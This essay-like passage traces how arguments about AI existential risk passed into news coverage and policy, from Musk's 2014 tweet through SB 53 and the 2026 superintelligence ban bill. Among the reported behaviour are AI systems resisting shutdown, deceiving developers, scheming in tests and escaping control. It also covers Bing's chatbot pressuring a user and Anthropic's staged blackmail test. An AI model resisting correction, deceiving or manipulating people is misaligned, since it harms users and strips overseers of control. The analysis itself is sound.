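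The fear had become more common in the newspaper before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* could have had any effect. The data end in mid-2016, just as that paper came out. The abstract style of the earlier writing therefore did not keep the subject out of the news.

Reporters did not always need a celebrity. AI coverage began to climb in late 2009, after advances in neural networks and a front-page story about the panel on AI's long-term future that Horvitz had co-chaired. One reporter that year had a meeting and familiar machines to write about. The article described computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of control over systems that did everything from waging war to "chatting with customers on the phone".

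### Musk recommends a book

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July 2014. On 3 August, Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter, adding that AI was potentially "more dangerous than nukes". The book did not reach American shops until September, so when American reporters covered the tweet, most of their readers could not yet buy it.

Some news stories gave Musk's fame as the reason to pay attention to his warnings about AI. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* said such comments would be easy to dismiss as overdramatic if they hadn't come from so prominent an inventor. *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014), an ABC News Radio item published by East Idaho News, admitted that the idea sounded like science fiction, "but when Elon Musk talks about the future, the world listens".

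In October, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*, Musk said that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" beside what was possible. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", and Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said he was concerned as well. Shermer's *Apocalypse A.I* later presented the three men's remarks together, as many writers did. By December, according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), Bostrom's book, Musk and Hawking had "the media buzzing".

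The Financial Times called the place of Bostrom's book on the bestseller list a surprise and noted Gates's strong recommendation. *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a long profile of Bostrom in The New Yorker, described the book as "a dense meditation". A difficult, abstract text can evidently sell well once famous people have praised it, though sales figures don't measure how many buyers followed the argument.

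Relying on famous people had a drawback. Slate Star Codex recalled that in about 2007 most people responded to AI risk by saying to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in it. Once Gates, Hawking and Musk had spoken up, the response became that no real experts in the field agreed with them. Both objections were about the speakers' standing rather than how they wrote. In *What AI researchers say about risks from AI* (May 2015), Krakovna complained that the media "relentlessly" focused on the same three public figures, and pointed readers to what AI researchers thought.

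The sociologist Vassilis Galanos studied this pattern more systematically. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) traced public warnings about AI in the press from 2014 to 2018 and followed them into government documents. Galanos called the people who issued the warnings "expanding experts", because they had undeniable expertise in other fields but questionable knowledge of AI. AI specialists were largely absent from the debate. In a later thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Galanos suggested that the warnings may even have worked as publicity for AI, since bad reviews can raise sales of little-known products.

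A chronology like this shows who spoke and in what order, but not whether the coverage would have been smaller or calmer without them. Specialists might not have been reassuring either, since Russell and others in the field were already worried. Still, Galanos's account fits the stories of August 2014 well, and this kind of coverage continued. The New York Times, the newspaper Fast and Horvitz had studied, was still presenting the debate as a quarrel between two billionaires in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (June 2018).

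### One argument in the book and in the news

Instrumental convergence, which gives a machine reason to seek resources and stay switched on without hating anyone, is central to Bostrom's book.

Raw Story (2014) covered Musk's tweet and described the book in a couple of sentences. Bostrom, it reported, argued that humanity would soon no longer be the most intelligent "animal" on the planet, and should prepare to coexist with a super-intelligent computer. Musk was "apparently convinced". The story then remarked that the idea of computers' descendants wiping out humanity was a popular one, found in *The Matrix* and the *Terminator* films. Compared with the argument in the book:

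- The claim that machines could become more intelligent than people survived, as did the advice to prepare.
- The machine's goals dropped out, and with them any reason why it would resist being switched off or compete with people for resources.
- The story added a famous believer, a comparison with nuclear weapons, two film series and the word "soon", although instrumental convergence implies nothing about dates.

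Goals matter most here, because they explain how a machine with a harmless purpose could be dangerous. Without them, a reader will wonder why a clever computer would attack anyone, and films supply an answer. Other stories went further. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk* described *Superintelligence* as a book that "involves a robot uprising". Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, compared Musk to the comic-book hero Tony Stark and called AI "a new villain". Musk's tweet had mentioned AI, but the headline changed it to robots. When Andrew Ng joked about evil machines and killer robots in 2015 and 2016, he was responding to a view much closer to these stories than to Bostrom's argument.

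A news story could still convey the argument, however. Chen (2014) wrote about the same book that September for *The Chronicle of Higher Education*. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* opens by suggesting that the end may come not from "an evil robot overlord" but from a superintelligence that "just wants more paper clips", and then blames science fiction for giving people the wrong picture. Chen had no accident to report either, but found a vivid opening in Bostrom's thought experiment, where other reporters had used films. Chen was writing for academics, who may have more patience for thought experiments than someone skimming technology news.

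People other than reporters also referred to films. *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, recommended the book for its detailed arguments "in support of your fears of Skynet". The Oxford Martin School, where Bostrom worked, mentioned *The Terminator* in the first sentence of its interview with him, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (Bostrom, 2014).

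### After ChatGPT

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave reporters a product that their readers could try. The Zurich political scientist Gilardi, who helped run the headline experiments, later proposed with colleagues that AI news contains four narratives: existential risk, immediate harms to society, a balance between the two, and effective accelerationism, which favours developing AI faster. For a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Horvathova closely read a selection of British news articles to see how they mix science fiction with reporting. Close reading is good for finding such mixtures but can't determine how common they are.

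The largest study is *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026). Its main sources were:

- 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from around the world, from January 2018 to June 2024
- 1,391,195 tweets from verified accounts, from January 2018 to April 2023
- 57 interviews with people who worked in AI, 30 of them in 2021 and 27 in 2023.

A program represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that appear in similar contexts, and then grouped the words into topics. The researchers asked the interviewees about these topics and identified three debates from their answers. The first is about method: whether engineers design AI's abilities or the abilities emerge from training on a huge scale. The second is about mind: whether an AI is a tool or something like a person. The third is about morality, especially whether to slow AI down or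 speed it up.

Existential risk bears on the last of the three but is not one of them. By this stage, much of the public argument was about a decision people could make, which was seldom true of the coverage in 2014. The debate about AI minds would have disappointed the founding authors, who had tried hard to stop readers from thinking of AI as a kind of person.

But Anthis and colleagues were looking for the ideas people use, and their method isn't suited to counting films or celebrities. The newspaper articles averaged 789 words, and the main analysis used only about 84 words from each. These came from the sentences close to a term such as "chatbot" or "big data", so a reference to *The Terminator* three paragraphs later would be left out.

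Academic writing is a useful comparison because journalists aren't responsible for its content. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two databases of scholarly journals for work on AI and existential risk. They removed duplicates and irrelevant items from the 233 results and analysed the remaining 81 peer-reviewed papers, each read by at least two of the three researchers. They found many bold claims with little support, and much speculation about machines with human qualities. One paper predicted that AI would develop motives as it became aware of its "own mortality", and another defined intelligent machines as sentient ones. Few papers discussed infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies.

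Some of the film-like elements in the news also appeared in scholarly journals. Bareis and colleagues used the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's phrase "radical foreshortening of the conditional" for a related habit, in which a writer starts with "if" and soon treats the event as settled. Raw Story's "soon" is a small example. But Bareis and colleagues left books and blogs out of their review, and therefore most of the texts that made the arguments famous. They also searched for phrases such as "human extinction" and "rogue AI", which will tend to turn up the more dramatic papers.

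Long podcast interviews gave the arguments more room. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures as AI improves, while Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could be final. Definitions and values played a larger part in disagreements about relationships with AI companions.

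The guests disagreed less about definitions than would be expected if vague terms had been the main obstacle. But they left about 40% of their definitions unstated, so the language models had to infer them and may have missed some disputes. The guests also had far longer to explain themselves than a reporter has in a short news story.

### What critics argued in the press

Academics had published a good deal about existential risk from AI, but most of the arguments against worrying about it appeared in opinion pieces, interviews and blogs. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed three of the critics' arguments to examine each step.

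The first claim is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Experiments on readers have found little sign of this, and Swoboda and colleagues thought the evidence from public life was weak too. They cited the blogger Erich Grunewald, who found that interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady as talk of extinction increased. They also doubted that such talk explains why technology executives are so prominent in policy debates, because executives in other industries, such as tobacco, gained influence by playing risks down. They accepted that companies could cause some distraction if they framed the subject in a "very abstract" way, discussed only systems that don't exist yet, and played down current harms. Few others in the debate treat abstraction itself as a possible cause of harm.

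The second argument is that AI is dangerous only when people are careless, greedy or malicious, so society should work on those failings, as it has reason to do anyway, and need not spend much on studying AI takeovers. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey attributed most of the risk to "the Natural stupidity of believing the hype". Swoboda and colleagues replied that researchers may have to study takeovers to find out which human failings matter. If every bad decision by an engineer counts as a human failing, the argument applies to any technology and gives no guidance about AI.

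The third argument is that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that people would notice and turn the computers off. Four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, gave the fullest version in the magazine *Noema* in 2023. They pointed out that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and cables, much as people depend on plants for oxygen. Before an AI could do without humanity, someone would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and each step would give people a chance to intervene.

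Swoboda and colleagues took this argument seriously only for the period before a superintelligence exists. Even then, they argued, people might not recognize a dangerous system in time or agree to stop building it. They noted that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. (Uuk, a co-author, worked for that institute.) Once a superintelligence exists, they thought, it could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into weapons systems and hide copies of itself, because by definition it would be better than people at nearly everything.

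That last reply shows why critics found the abstract style frustrating. Richards and colleagues had asked how a machine would get its chips, and the answer they got follows from the definition of "superintelligence". A detailed account of how an AI might obtain hardware would have addressed the question better, even if it were wrong.

Other critics disagreed with the content. In 2024, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". She didn't believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, which amounts to rejecting the orthogonality thesis. By then, Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the danger, so critics could no longer say that the famous people giving warnings knew nothing about AI. They still called the claims speculative, which suggests that the speakers' lack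 of expertise had never been their only objection.

### A missing event or a newsroom habit?

The 2014 coverage has two plausible explanations. One is that an abstract argument gives reporters no event to cover, nothing to photograph, and only philosophers to interview, so they turn to celebrities and films for material. The other is that newsrooms treat any new technology this way, regardless of how its critics write.

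The stories about Musk's tweet support the first explanation, because reporters openly justified covering the subject by his fame. But they first remarked that the idea sounded overdramatic or like science fiction, and they were reacting to an extreme conclusion at least as much as to an abstract argument. The radio item that included Musk's views on *Guardians of the Galaxy* also suggests that some newsrooms would have covered anything he tweeted that weekend.

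Reporters plainly did not need the founding texts to think of films. In 1985, long before Bostrom or Yudkowsky wrote about AI, the philosopher Margaret Boden complained that many media descriptions of it were sensational, whether they were about its "wonders" or its "dangers". Galanos quotes her adding that AI researchers sometimes encouraged this with "ill-judged remarks". Fast and Horvitz found that the link between AI and science fiction in *The New York Times* was strongest in the early 1990s. This finding needs some care, since their data covered the whole newspaper, presumably including film and book reviews, and they also found that AI articles increasingly mentioned fiction over the full thirty years. Even so, habit probably explains most of the film imagery, while the reliance on celebrities owes more to how hard the conclusion was to believe.

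A comparison with another technology would be a better test. It could sort news stories into four groups like these:

| | Harm that has happened | Harm that nobody has seen |
|---|---|---|
| AI | A self-driving car kills a pedestrian | A superintelligence escapes control |
| Genetic engineering | A patient dies in a gene-therapy trial | Engineered people replace ordinary ones |

If reporters mention films and celebrities because they have no real case to report, both should be much more common in the right-hand column, whatever the technology. If newsrooms cover all technology this way, the two columns should be similar. If films appear in every kind of story about AI but rarely in stories about genes, the likely cause is filmmakers' long interest in robots.

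The right-hand column also contains the more extreme outcomes, so the test would need a danger that is extreme but has precedents, such as asteroid strikes. A large strike could end civilization, and earlier ones left craters that can be photographed. The newspaper archive that Fast and Horvitz used covers all of these subjects, and paid readers could mark films and famous names as easily as they marked hopes and fears.

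## What policymakers took up and what they set aside

Officials who act on a warning about AI usually have to write down their reasons, so their reports, speeches and bills are good evidence of which parts of the early case for AI risk reached governments. Politicians mostly repeated the conclusion and named the eminent people who believed it, while the reasoning appeared in technical papers and legal definitions.

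### Superintelligence in 2016 and 2018

In October 2016, the Obama White House published a report on the future of AI that dealt with superintelligence in a few paragraphs. Officials accurately described Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, then a "dystopian vision" in which machines beyond human control might drive humanity extinct. They noted that science fiction had long told this story and that "influential industry leaders" had recently drawn attention to it.

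Like Raw Story's account of Bostrom's book, the passage leaves out the machine's goals, so the officials could contrast it with a "more positive view" in which researchers simply build helpful machines.

Policymakers had other reasons for setting the subject aside. They thought that general AI was at least decades away, and that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears about it were justified. Those policies were to deal with current problems of security, privacy and safety, and to fund research on later ones. To answer this argument, someone would have had to name a policy that made sense only if the fears were justified, such as a limit on training the largest systems, rather than explain Bostrom's reasoning more clearly.

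Policymakers were more receptive to the concrete version of the argument. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) notes that the White House report discusses the open problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published only four months earlier. Officials thus treated these problems as engineering and the more abstract arguments as speculation. The concrete style may have helped, but the paper also came from Google and made no claim about extinction.

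MIRI also quoted an interview in which Obama discussed Bostrom's book. Obama thought general AI was "still a reasonably long way away" and had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers. He thought it somewhat prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general AI was coming, and mentioned that "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk".

In Britain, existential-risk researchers took care not to sound alarmist. The evidence they sent to a House of Lords inquiry in October 2017 opened with the benefits of AI and how fairly society would share them (Beard, 2017, *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*). The committee still set superintelligence aside. In its report, *AI in the UK* (2018), it wrote that it had discussed machines far cleverer than people but believed the real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing,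 nature".

The peers' own style was concrete. They opened with an imaginary day in which the reader gets a suspicious email, a quick chest X-ray result and a call with a bank employee who turns out to be software. Footnotes linked most of these events to existing products or research. Nobody in 2018 could have done the same for a scenario about superintelligence.

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence also had a historical reason for caution, because excitement about AI had twice collapsed into an "AI winter" when researchers failed to deliver what they had promised. It thought that AI-specific regulation was "not appropriate at this stage", but recommended a global summit on international norms, five years before Britain held one. The Liberal Democrats' digital spokesperson in the Lords introduced the report in PoliticsHome's *The future of Artificial Intelligence*.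 The article began with Musk's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons and Mark Zuckerberg's optimism, then said that the committee had looked beyond such "forecasts of doom".

### A warning about existence, heard as one about jobs

On 16 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing by playing a recording that sounded like him. Software had cloned his voice from his speeches, and ChatGPT had written the remarks. He asked what would have happened if the recording had endorsed Ukraine's surrender.

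Blumenthal later read out Altman's written warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own biggest long-term nightmare. Altman answered the question about jobs. Another witness, Gary Marcus, then told the senators that he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear. Altman followed by saying that if the technology went wrong, it could "go quite wrong".

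"The continued existence of humanity" was already plain language, so simpler wording probably wouldn't have helped. The phrase came from a 2015 blog post in which Altman also explained that a machine could wipe people out without being evil, while pursuing some other goal. Blumenthal quoted the conclusion without this explanation. A listener who hears an extreme conclusion without a mechanism may replace it with the worst outcome that seems believable, which for a senator could well be mass unemployment. Blumenthal may also have been offering Altman a respectable way to back away from the claim, and Altman, who was running a company, had little reason to refuse.

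Blumenthal came to understand the claim well. In September 2025, he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to test advanced AI systems. Its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend or subverting attempts to shut it down. By then he had heard from other witnesses, including Russell and Bengio, and AI had become much more capable.

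### Two texts and their signatures

The Future of Life Institute had published its pause letter that March, asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter put its case as a series of questions, first about propaganda and jobs, then about whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", a line that Bareis and colleagues quote. The letter did not explain why such minds would replace anyone. A note listed further reading, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

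The extinction statement, published in May, was a single sentence that deliberately gave no reasons. The list of signatures was a large part of the message, since the Center for AI Safety said it wanted to open up discussion and publicize how many experts took the most severe risks seriously.

On 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk to the European Parliament as a warning from hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts. In the same speech, she offered AI start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers. Bareis and colleagues cite the speech as a sign that the idea of catastrophic AI was already shaping policy. It does show that the warning had become respectable enough for the Commission's president to repeat. But the Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021,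 before the statement appeared, and her offer to start-ups suggests that she did not expect AI to cause a catastrophe soon.

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the sentence in October, a few days before hosting an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He said that in extreme and unlikely cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, and then told people not to lose sleep over it.

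Sunak's scientific advisers examined the reasoning more closely. In a paper for the summit, the Government Office for Science set out what would have to happen for an AI system to threaten humanity's existence:

1. The system would have to gain control, or people would have to give it control, over something with very large effects, such as weapons or financial systems.
2. It would need the ability to manipulate those systems.
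3. It would also have to defeat people's attempts to stop it.

The advisers found too little evidence to rule this out, and added that many experts considered it very unlikely. An official who doubted the danger could see which step to dispute, but could not do so with the one-sentence statement.

In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase at least as abstract as anything in Omohundro's paper, and does not use the words "extinction" or "superintelligence". The abstract wording helped diplomats because governments that disagreed about the danger could all sign the declaration.

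European legislators repeated the phrase almost word for word in the introductory text of the AI Act, which they adopted in 2024. A code of practice under that law, which followed in July 2025, lists loss of control among four dangers that makers of the most advanced models should assess. Bareis and colleagues note that Bengio chaired one of the working groups on the code. So the abstract idea entered European rules in dry technical language, with specialists involved, after the dramatic version had attracted attention.

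Vice-President Kamala Harris, who was in London for the summit, took the opposite approach and applied the campaigners' most abstract word to a present harm. She asked whether a faulty algorithm that cut an elderly man off from his health care was not "existential for him".

### California's two bills

California provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison. State senator Scott Wiener wrote two bills on catastrophic risk from AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later.

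| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example from weapons, cyberattacks or an AI acting with little oversight | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident, for example one in which an AI evades its developer's control |
| Main duties | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe, be able to shut the model down fully, and hire outside auditors | Publish a safety plan, follow it, and publish a report on each new model |
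| Incidents to report | Events that raise the risk of catastrophe, such as theft of a model or an AI acting without a user's request | Injury or death from loss of control, and an AI that deceives its developer outside a test in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe |
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

Critics attacked SB 1047 for regulating AI systems that did not exist. Bareis and colleagues quote a description of the bill's purpose as preventing harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", and report the complaint that such bills draw attention away from immediate problems. Shortly before he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked which AI risks were "demonstrable" and which were "hypothetical", and said he could not solve for everything.

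Newsom's veto message was more sympathetic to hypothetical risks. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". But he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, when smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it ignored where people used the models. He also wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do.

Newsom sought advice from a group of academics that included Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. In June 2025, the group recommended a system for reporting incidents. It also defended acting before any disaster, arguing that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great harm without seeing one explode. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because physicists understand how a bomb works and nobody has a comparable theory of advanced AI. But the group accepted one of the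 early authors' main points about method, that a lack of precedent is not a reason to wait.

SB 53, which Newsom signed, is more explicit about hypothetical risk than SB 1047, which he vetoed. It names evasion of control as a form of catastrophe and counts a model deceiving its developer as an incident even before anyone is hurt. But it requires much less of companies. Unlike SB 1047, it doesn't require an off switch or outside audits, and most companies can comply by publishing and following documents like those they already write. Newsom probably changed his mind more because the law required less than because of how Wiener described the threat.

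The reporting rules may matter more in the long run. In 2016, officials had no systematic way to learn whether a laboratory's model had resisted its operators. SB 53 requires companies to report some of the concrete cases that early writers on AI risk lacked.

### What campaigners tell legislators

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, has published advice on briefing politicians. In May 2025, its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez described meetings with more than 70 British parliamentarians. Few of them had followed the subject closely, and she recommended plain explanations without jargon, along with statements from recognized experts. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed the group's campaign.

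ControlAI depends on donors, so it has an interest in showing that its methods work. It met only politicians who agreed to a meeting, and it did not test one explanation against another. Its account is still useful as a record of what a campaign told legislators when it was free to choose its message.

The peer who opened a Lords debate on 8 January 2026 thanked ControlAI for help with the speech, then quoted a warning from the head of the security service MI5 about AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (Westminster Brief). The extinction statement came next, followed by an estimate from Anthropic's chief executive that AI has a 10% to 25% chance of destroying humanity (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 29 January, a peer quoted the government's AI Security Institute on "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" (Parallel Parliament).

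Peers did sometimes explain the reasoning behind the risk. *A pause on superintelligent AI?*, by lovkush, includes a speech in which a peer described two ways of losing control of a superintelligence. It might improve itself too quickly for anyone to intervene, or it might learn that "gaining resources, influence and protection from shutdown" would help it reach its long-term goals. These are Good's and Omohundro's arguments, respectively, stated in a few lines without the phrase "instrumental convergence". The peer then cited surveys of experts and said that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation.

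The government was unmoved. Its official answer in the Lords on 26 January 2026 described superintelligence as "the subject of ongoing debate regarding its definition and whether it is achievable" (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*). Cegłowski had complained about wooly definitions ten years earlier. The complaint also gives ministers a reason to postpone a decision until the debate ends.

### A ban in Washington and an essay in Beijing

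U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders changed the evidence he cited within a single year. On 25 March 2026, he introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill's findings begin with famous people. The official summary, *Section by Section* (2026), quotes Musk on "summoning the demon" and puts his fortune at $826.6 billion. The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, quotes the 2023 pause letter and lists Musk, Bengio and Russell among its signatories.

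On 3 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. This time, their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), opened with companies' recent losses of control over their own systems, including the one that ended in the attack on Hugging Face. They said the companies should keep their past promises to stop if this happened. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) also linked the bill to that attack.

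Sanders and Casar's summary *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* and news reports of the bill's text show how policymakers treated the founding concepts.

| Concept | In the early texts | In the 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field | AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity |
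| Intelligence explosion | A prediction about machines that design better machines | A banned trait, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research |
| Instrumental convergence | A reason why machines with many different goals would resist being switched off | A list of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands |
| Orthogonality thesis | A reason not to expect a clever machine to share human values | Absent from the summary |

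The bill therefore takes most of the early argument for granted. Omohundro and Bostrom tried to show that a machine would have a reason to resist its operators. Sanders and Casar would ban any machine able to resist them, whatever its goals. This is sensible for a law, because an inspector can test a machine's abilities more easily than its motives. It also means the sponsors don't have to defend the disputed claim about goals.

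Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence brings back an old problem with general wording. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), the bill bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits, defined as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. It mentions recursive self-improvement, the modern name for the process behind Good's intelligence explosion, only once and never defines it. The sponsors had said that current models can automate research to build smarter AI, so Reason concluded that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. Casar has since proposed a "skinny" bill aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which would need a definition of the term even more.

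Other listed traits include deceiving people and helping to design biological weapons, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports. Sanders compared the possible disaster to Chernobyl and to a pandemic, and the penalty of up to 20 years in prison resembles the one for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Voters can learn from such comparisons how serious the danger is, but not how it would come about. Sanders also appealed to expert authority. When he called AI a "national emergency" in December, he described it as a product that "leading experts warn could potentially wipe out all of humanity", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

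That November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide. The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

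The essay and the September announcement have very different politics, but both start with the behaviour of existing systems and move on to a much larger danger. *Qiushi* openly presents Good's old idea as a threat to human survival, whereas the bill turns it into a technical trait for regulators to find. Neither text is settled policy, since Congress has not passed the bill and an essay in a Party journal does not bind the government.

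In 2016 the White House had also discussed an intelligence explosion and human extinction in the same passage, and concluded that these possibilities should have little effect on policy. The idea was no less abstract when *Qiushi* took it up ten years later, but by then writers could point to machines that seemed to be heading toward an intelligence explosion.

### Lobbying, rivalry and better machines

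Progress in AI explains the timing of official interest better than changes in style do. The Lords were writing about voice assistants in 2018, and the Senate hearing came six months after ChatGPT's release. But progress alone doesn't explain which proposals succeeded, because governments facing the same technology made different choices.

Lobbying explains some of these choices. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, asked for its defeat or veto. SB 53 required less of companies and met less resistance, and Anthropic endorsed it. The president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called the 2026 ban "a profound mistake" that would deprive Americans of medical breakthroughs and lower prices (ITIF, 2026). Opponents of the ban did not complain that its sponsors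 had argued too abstractly.

Rivalry between countries may matter even more. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Official interest in the United States was falling even as the evidence for loss of control became more concrete, with researchers beginning to report language models that schemed in tests. Casar said that some people, including in the technology industry, resisted a pause at home unless other countries agreed to one. Explaining the danger better could not remove that objection, because it is an objection to acting alone.

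In September 2026, Donald Trump told the United Nations that he would say "superintelligence" from now on, because the word "artificial" makes AI "sound fake". He added, according to Roll Call, that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Bostrom had argued in 2014 that the first project to build a superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and that this called for great care. Trump seems to have accepted nearly the same premise, but took it as a reason to stay ahead of China.

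## What incidents changed

By late 2026, a politician who wanted to warn about superintelligence could start with something an AI system had done. Bostrom and Omohundro had no such example. If people dismissed the early arguments mainly for lack of examples, concern should have jumped once there were some. Concern did rise, but often before an incident or partly for other reasons, and people also learned from each incident that AI had become more powerful.

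### Events that focus attention

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a crisis that draws attention to a neglected problem. John Kingdon coined it in 1984, and Thomas Birkland later narrowed it, as DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues explain in *During Disaster* (2021). Birkland meant a sudden and fairly rare event that harms a particular place or group, or reveals that such harm is possible. The public and policymakers must also learn of it at almost the same time.

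Such events differ greatly in their effects. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill caused visible damage and ended fourteen years of deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had what a summary of Birkland calls "intangible effects", and it led to less change in a debate that was already polarized.

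A single event is seldom enough to bring about new policy. DeLeo and colleagues report that opportunities for new policy tend to open after experience of a problem has built up. They also describe a cycle, first set out by Anthony Downs in 1972, in which alarm fades as people realize what the remedies would cost.

It is hard to measure how much an incident changed opinion. Pollsters can compare answers from before and after, but the difference includes the effect of everything else that happened in between. Separating those effects would take a control group that never heard about the incident, and a national news story leaves no such group. Pollsters can partly make up for this by also asking about something the incident should not affect. If worry about human extinction and worry about deepfakes rise by similar amounts over the same months, an incident that had nothing to do with deepfakes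 probably explains little of either rise.

### Bing's chatbot

In February 2023, Microsoft began testing a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Kevin Roose, a columnist at *The New York Times*, talked to it for two hours and published the transcript. The chatbot told Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Roose had partly steered the conversation by encouraging it to describe a hidden "shadow self", but he came away more worried about AI manipulating people than about AI getting facts wrong. Within days, Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

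On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". It found that 46% were concerned, 19% very and 27% somewhat. In March, however, OpenAI had released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute had published its pause letter, and Yudkowsky had predicted in *Time* that everyone would die, so nobody can say how much of the concern was due to Bing.

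The concern had not grown by that November, when YouGov repeated the question with 1,989 people and 43% were concerned. AI ranked behind four other threats to human survival in a Rethink Priorities (2023) poll of 2,444 American adults on 14 April.

Search data suggest that a written statement did more than the Bing chatbot to interest people in extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues examined worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout but peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the statement, because someone who has just read about "the risk of extinction from AI" is likely to type those words, while someone alarmed by Roose's column would have searched for the chatbot.

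### A blackmail test in the news

The blackmail that Anthropic reported in 2025 happened in a staged test, so it was not strictly an incident. The executive and his affair were fictional, and no real person received a threat. But the story reached the public much as an incident would. Anthropic first described the behaviour in May, when it released Claude Opus 4, and published its tests of 16 models in June. A reader who saw only a headline about an AI resorting to blackmail could easily have thought it had happened to a real person.

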